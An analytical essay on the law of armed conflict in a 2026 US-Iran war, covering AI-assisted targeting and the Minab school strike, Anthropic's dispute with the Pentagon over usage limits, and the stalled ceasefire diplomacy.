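American forces have used AI more in this war than in any earlier one. Their main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously moved potential targets by hand through eight or nine systems. Anthropic's language model Claude also helped sift data and flag possible targets, according to Lyngaas's sources.

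The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. About two weeks later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said American and Israeli aircraft had struck more than 15,000. Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region during the 2025 war, said his command had built a system that could attack over 1,000 targets a day, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it.

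People could check a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, if enough of them worked at the same time. If each check takes half an hour, the list takes 500 hours of work, which requires about 21 people on duty at all times. Planners can also prepare much of the list before a war begins. A proper check takes longer when it requires information beyond the file, such as a new satellite picture or a specialist's opinion on whether a building still has its old purpose. If that takes eight hours of work per target, the same list requires about 333 people on duty at all times.

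Dunlap treats the number of targets as evidence of care. Iran had by then claimed 1,444 civilian casualties, or about one for every ten targets, a ratio he calls astonishingly precise. That average may well be low by historical standards, but the law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately. An unlawful strike remains unlawful even if hundreds of strikes on radar stations harmed no civilians.

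Iran also broke rules from the start. D'Alessandra calls its retaliation indiscriminate, and the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab states, said in November that Iran had hit member states with more than 7,000 missiles and drones. Iran had threatened before the war to strike its neighbours if anyone attacked it, so although its government was in far greater danger than America's, it was carrying out a plan rather than casting off the law in desperation. This is consistent with Morrow's finding that most breaches come early in a war.

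AI also affected what Iran attacked. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that Iran repeatedly struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that provided many civilian services. A data centre that runs targeting software could qualify as a military objective, but if it also stores hospital records, an attacker must still weigh the harm to patients. Armies that rent computing power from ordinary companies therefore put at risk any civilian services that share the same buildings.

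### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media, quoted by Lyngaas, reported at least 168 children killed. Just Security reported around 170 people killed, most of them children.

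The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and satellite pictures from the next year showed a football field and painted playground markings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Free Press Journal adds that targeting officials reportedly relied on a satellite image about seven years old, which did not show the school.

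Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described several other failures to Bloomberg. Trump's administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and they never reviewed the site. Some people at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, relied too much on Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence.

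Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the company later built tools to search existing intelligence for signs that a target was wrong. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, while officers showed an unusual kind of automation bias by trusting it to check the military's own records, a task nobody had given it.

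According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), no reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The Pentagon has held the same position throughout, and Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He may be right that people approved every target, but their approval did not prevent the strike on the school because they had the wrong file. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

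UN investigators reached a harsher conclusion the next day, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike that scattered tungsten pellets killed 22 people. The investigators were not a court, and their report is not legally binding. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school. The Pentagon's own report had been nearly finished for months but remained unpublished.

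The rule of precautions requires only as much checking as is feasible, and an army under surprise attack has less time to check than one that chooses when to attack. The United States chose when to attack, so it could have spent another week comparing its target list with recent pictures. The main drawbacks would have been a missed chance to kill Khamenei and perhaps some loss of surprise. Following the law in Minab would have meant giving up some military advantage, but it would not have put American survival at risk.

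### A supplier with narrower limits than the law's

Claude was in use during the war despite a recent dispute between the government and its maker, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but the company had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems.

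The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that no commander should have to worry about a company's permission during an operation. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The law of armed conflict partly supports both. It holds commanders responsible for each attack, as the Pentagon says, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the steps leading to it.

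On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under a procurement law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

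Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab. They concern weapons that act without a person, and in that strike the software advised people, who gave the final approval. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for a legal rule because the Pentagon can buy from another company. But refusing does give the supplier some influence before a war starts, when lawyers and inspectors usually have none.

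### Ceasefires without a settlement

Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender on 6 March. Just over a month later he accepted a ceasefire, and in June he signed terms that met many of Iran's demands.

| 2026 | Step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire | Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States began a naval blockade on 13 April |
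| 21 April | Trump extended the ceasefire without a time limit | He kept the blockade, and both sides accused each other of violations |
| 17 June | The two presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum | The two sides exchanged strikes in late June, paused, and resumed fighting on 8 July |
| 14 July | The United States imposed a second blockade | It was still in force in December |
| 17 August | The 60 days for a final deal ran out | The sides had made too little progress for a deal |
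| 20 September | Iran announced seven conditions for new talks | The sides could not agree on who should move first |

The wording of the June memorandum comes largely from international law. The text, published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), commits both countries to end military operations permanently, to refrain from threatening or using force against each other, and to stay out of each other's internal affairs. The two countries planned to have the Security Council endorse the final deal in a binding resolution and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) calls it ironic that Trump had to rely on institutions he distrusts to get out of his war.

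National interest explains the timing of the agreement better than international law does. Stuster notes that the two sides reached it just as oil experts were warning that shrinking reserves would make fuel prices jump. The United States dropped its demands about Iran's missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. Iran was to receive immediate relief from oil sanctions and access to frozen funds, and later a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion.

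The law could not make either side trust the other. The United States promised not to attack Iran, but it was already bound by that promise under the UN Charter, and its forces had attacked Iran twice since June 2025. The two governments left the monitoring system to be settled later. The International Law and Security Forum, a project at Arizona State University, concluded that the memorandum was not clearly binding on either signatory and did not bind Israel at all. Yet the memorandum's first paragraph promised an end to the fighting in Lebanon, where Israel was at war with Hezbollah.

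Even the memorandum's references to law left room for dispute. It required free passage through Hormuz for only 60 days, after which Iran and Oman would work out how to administer the strait "in line with applicable international law and the sovereign rights of coastal states". The United States could cite "applicable international law" against any toll, while Iran could cite "sovereign rights" to justify one. Chatham House thinks Iran had no good legal basis for a toll, since ships had paid nothing before the war and needed no new services.

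The disagreement soon became violent. Eight days after the signing, an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait, and several days of strikes and counterstrikes followed, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). An American official then announced a halt, which lasted little more than a week.

Najandimanesh (2026), a lawyer in Tehran, asks in *Bombs for Bargains* whether Iran can validly consent to a treaty under sustained military pressure, since Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties procured by unlawful force. The June terms are a poor example of coercion, because the stronger side made most of the concessions. The question would be more serious if the blockade eventually forced Iran to give up enriching uranium. On the strict reading of Article 52, Iran would then have to show that it could not have refused, and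 its rejection of American terms so far would make that harder.

By August Iran was demanding more. Just Security's *Iran's Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026) lists demands that the United States withdraw its naval and air forces from around Iran, pay full compensation for the damage, and never again threaten Iran or insult its religious or national values. Under international law, a state that wages an unlawful war owes compensation for the harm it causes, but no rule forbids a government to insult another's values. Iran's claim to control Hormuz has even less legal support, because keeping an international strait closed harms many countries that never attacked Iran.

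Hassan Qashqavi, spokesman for the Iranian parliament's national security committee, also questioned the nuclear treaty that the war was supposed to protect. In November he asked whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant for wartime, when the United States bombs nuclear sites, or only for peacetime. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026) stresses that he does not speak for the government. But the treaty lets a member leave over its "supreme interests", and Iran, which has lost its leader and many of its nuclear sites to bombing, could make that argument more easily than most countries. It has already refused to readmit inspectors while the war continues.

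By mid-November each government believed that waiting would help it, according to Khaleej Times. Trump expected the blockade to force Iran to give way. Iran's leaders were encouraged by his party's losses in the midterm elections, and wanted the blockade lifted and their oil sales restored before any serious talks. In the bargaining model's terms, the two governments' forecasts differed too much for a deal, and neither trusted the other to keep one.

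The Gulf states had meanwhile warned Trump that Iran would hit their oil and gas facilities if he bombed it again, and he held back partly for fear of such reprisals. Iran had gained some protection by attacking countries it had no right to attack. This is hard for the realists' critics to answer, because other states could spend many years punishing Iran for its conduct, but its government benefited within months, while it was still trying to survive.

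In early December Qatari mediators were still passing messages, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 4 December Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was open to new talks although it had been attacked three times while negotiating. An American F-16 crashed near Hormuz the same day, and Trump said he did not know whether anyone had shot it down, as reported in Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* (in Vietnamese).

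The next day Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). An Iranian naval commander said traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 per cent.

### What one war can show

D'Alessandra thinks Trump and many of his officials seem to regard international law as irrelevant to American conduct. They still argued in legal terms, even though Waltz could have sent the Council a list of American interests instead and Rubinstein could have stayed silent.

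They probably wanted things that only a legal argument could get them. Spain and, at least at first, Britain had restricted military cooperation to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal. Rubinstein also published his memorandum days before a 1 May deadline for Congress to approve the war (Lewis and Zengerle, 2026, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*). Iran's leaders likewise complained of aggression and demanded compensation while firing at countries that had not attacked them.

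The same arguments show how far a government can stretch the law. Early in the war, Trump claimed, among other reasons, that Iran had been about to attack first. Fifty-two days in, Rubinstein argued not that an attack had been imminent but that the war had started years earlier. If a government can meet the conditions for self-defence by choosing an earlier start date for the war, those conditions hardly restrain it.

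One war can't establish how often this happens, and this one is a better test of how Iran acts under threat than of how the United States does, because the survival of the United States was never in doubt. To judge whether law influenced Trump's decision, historians would need to know what his lawyers told him before 28 February and whether he gave up any option because of their advice.
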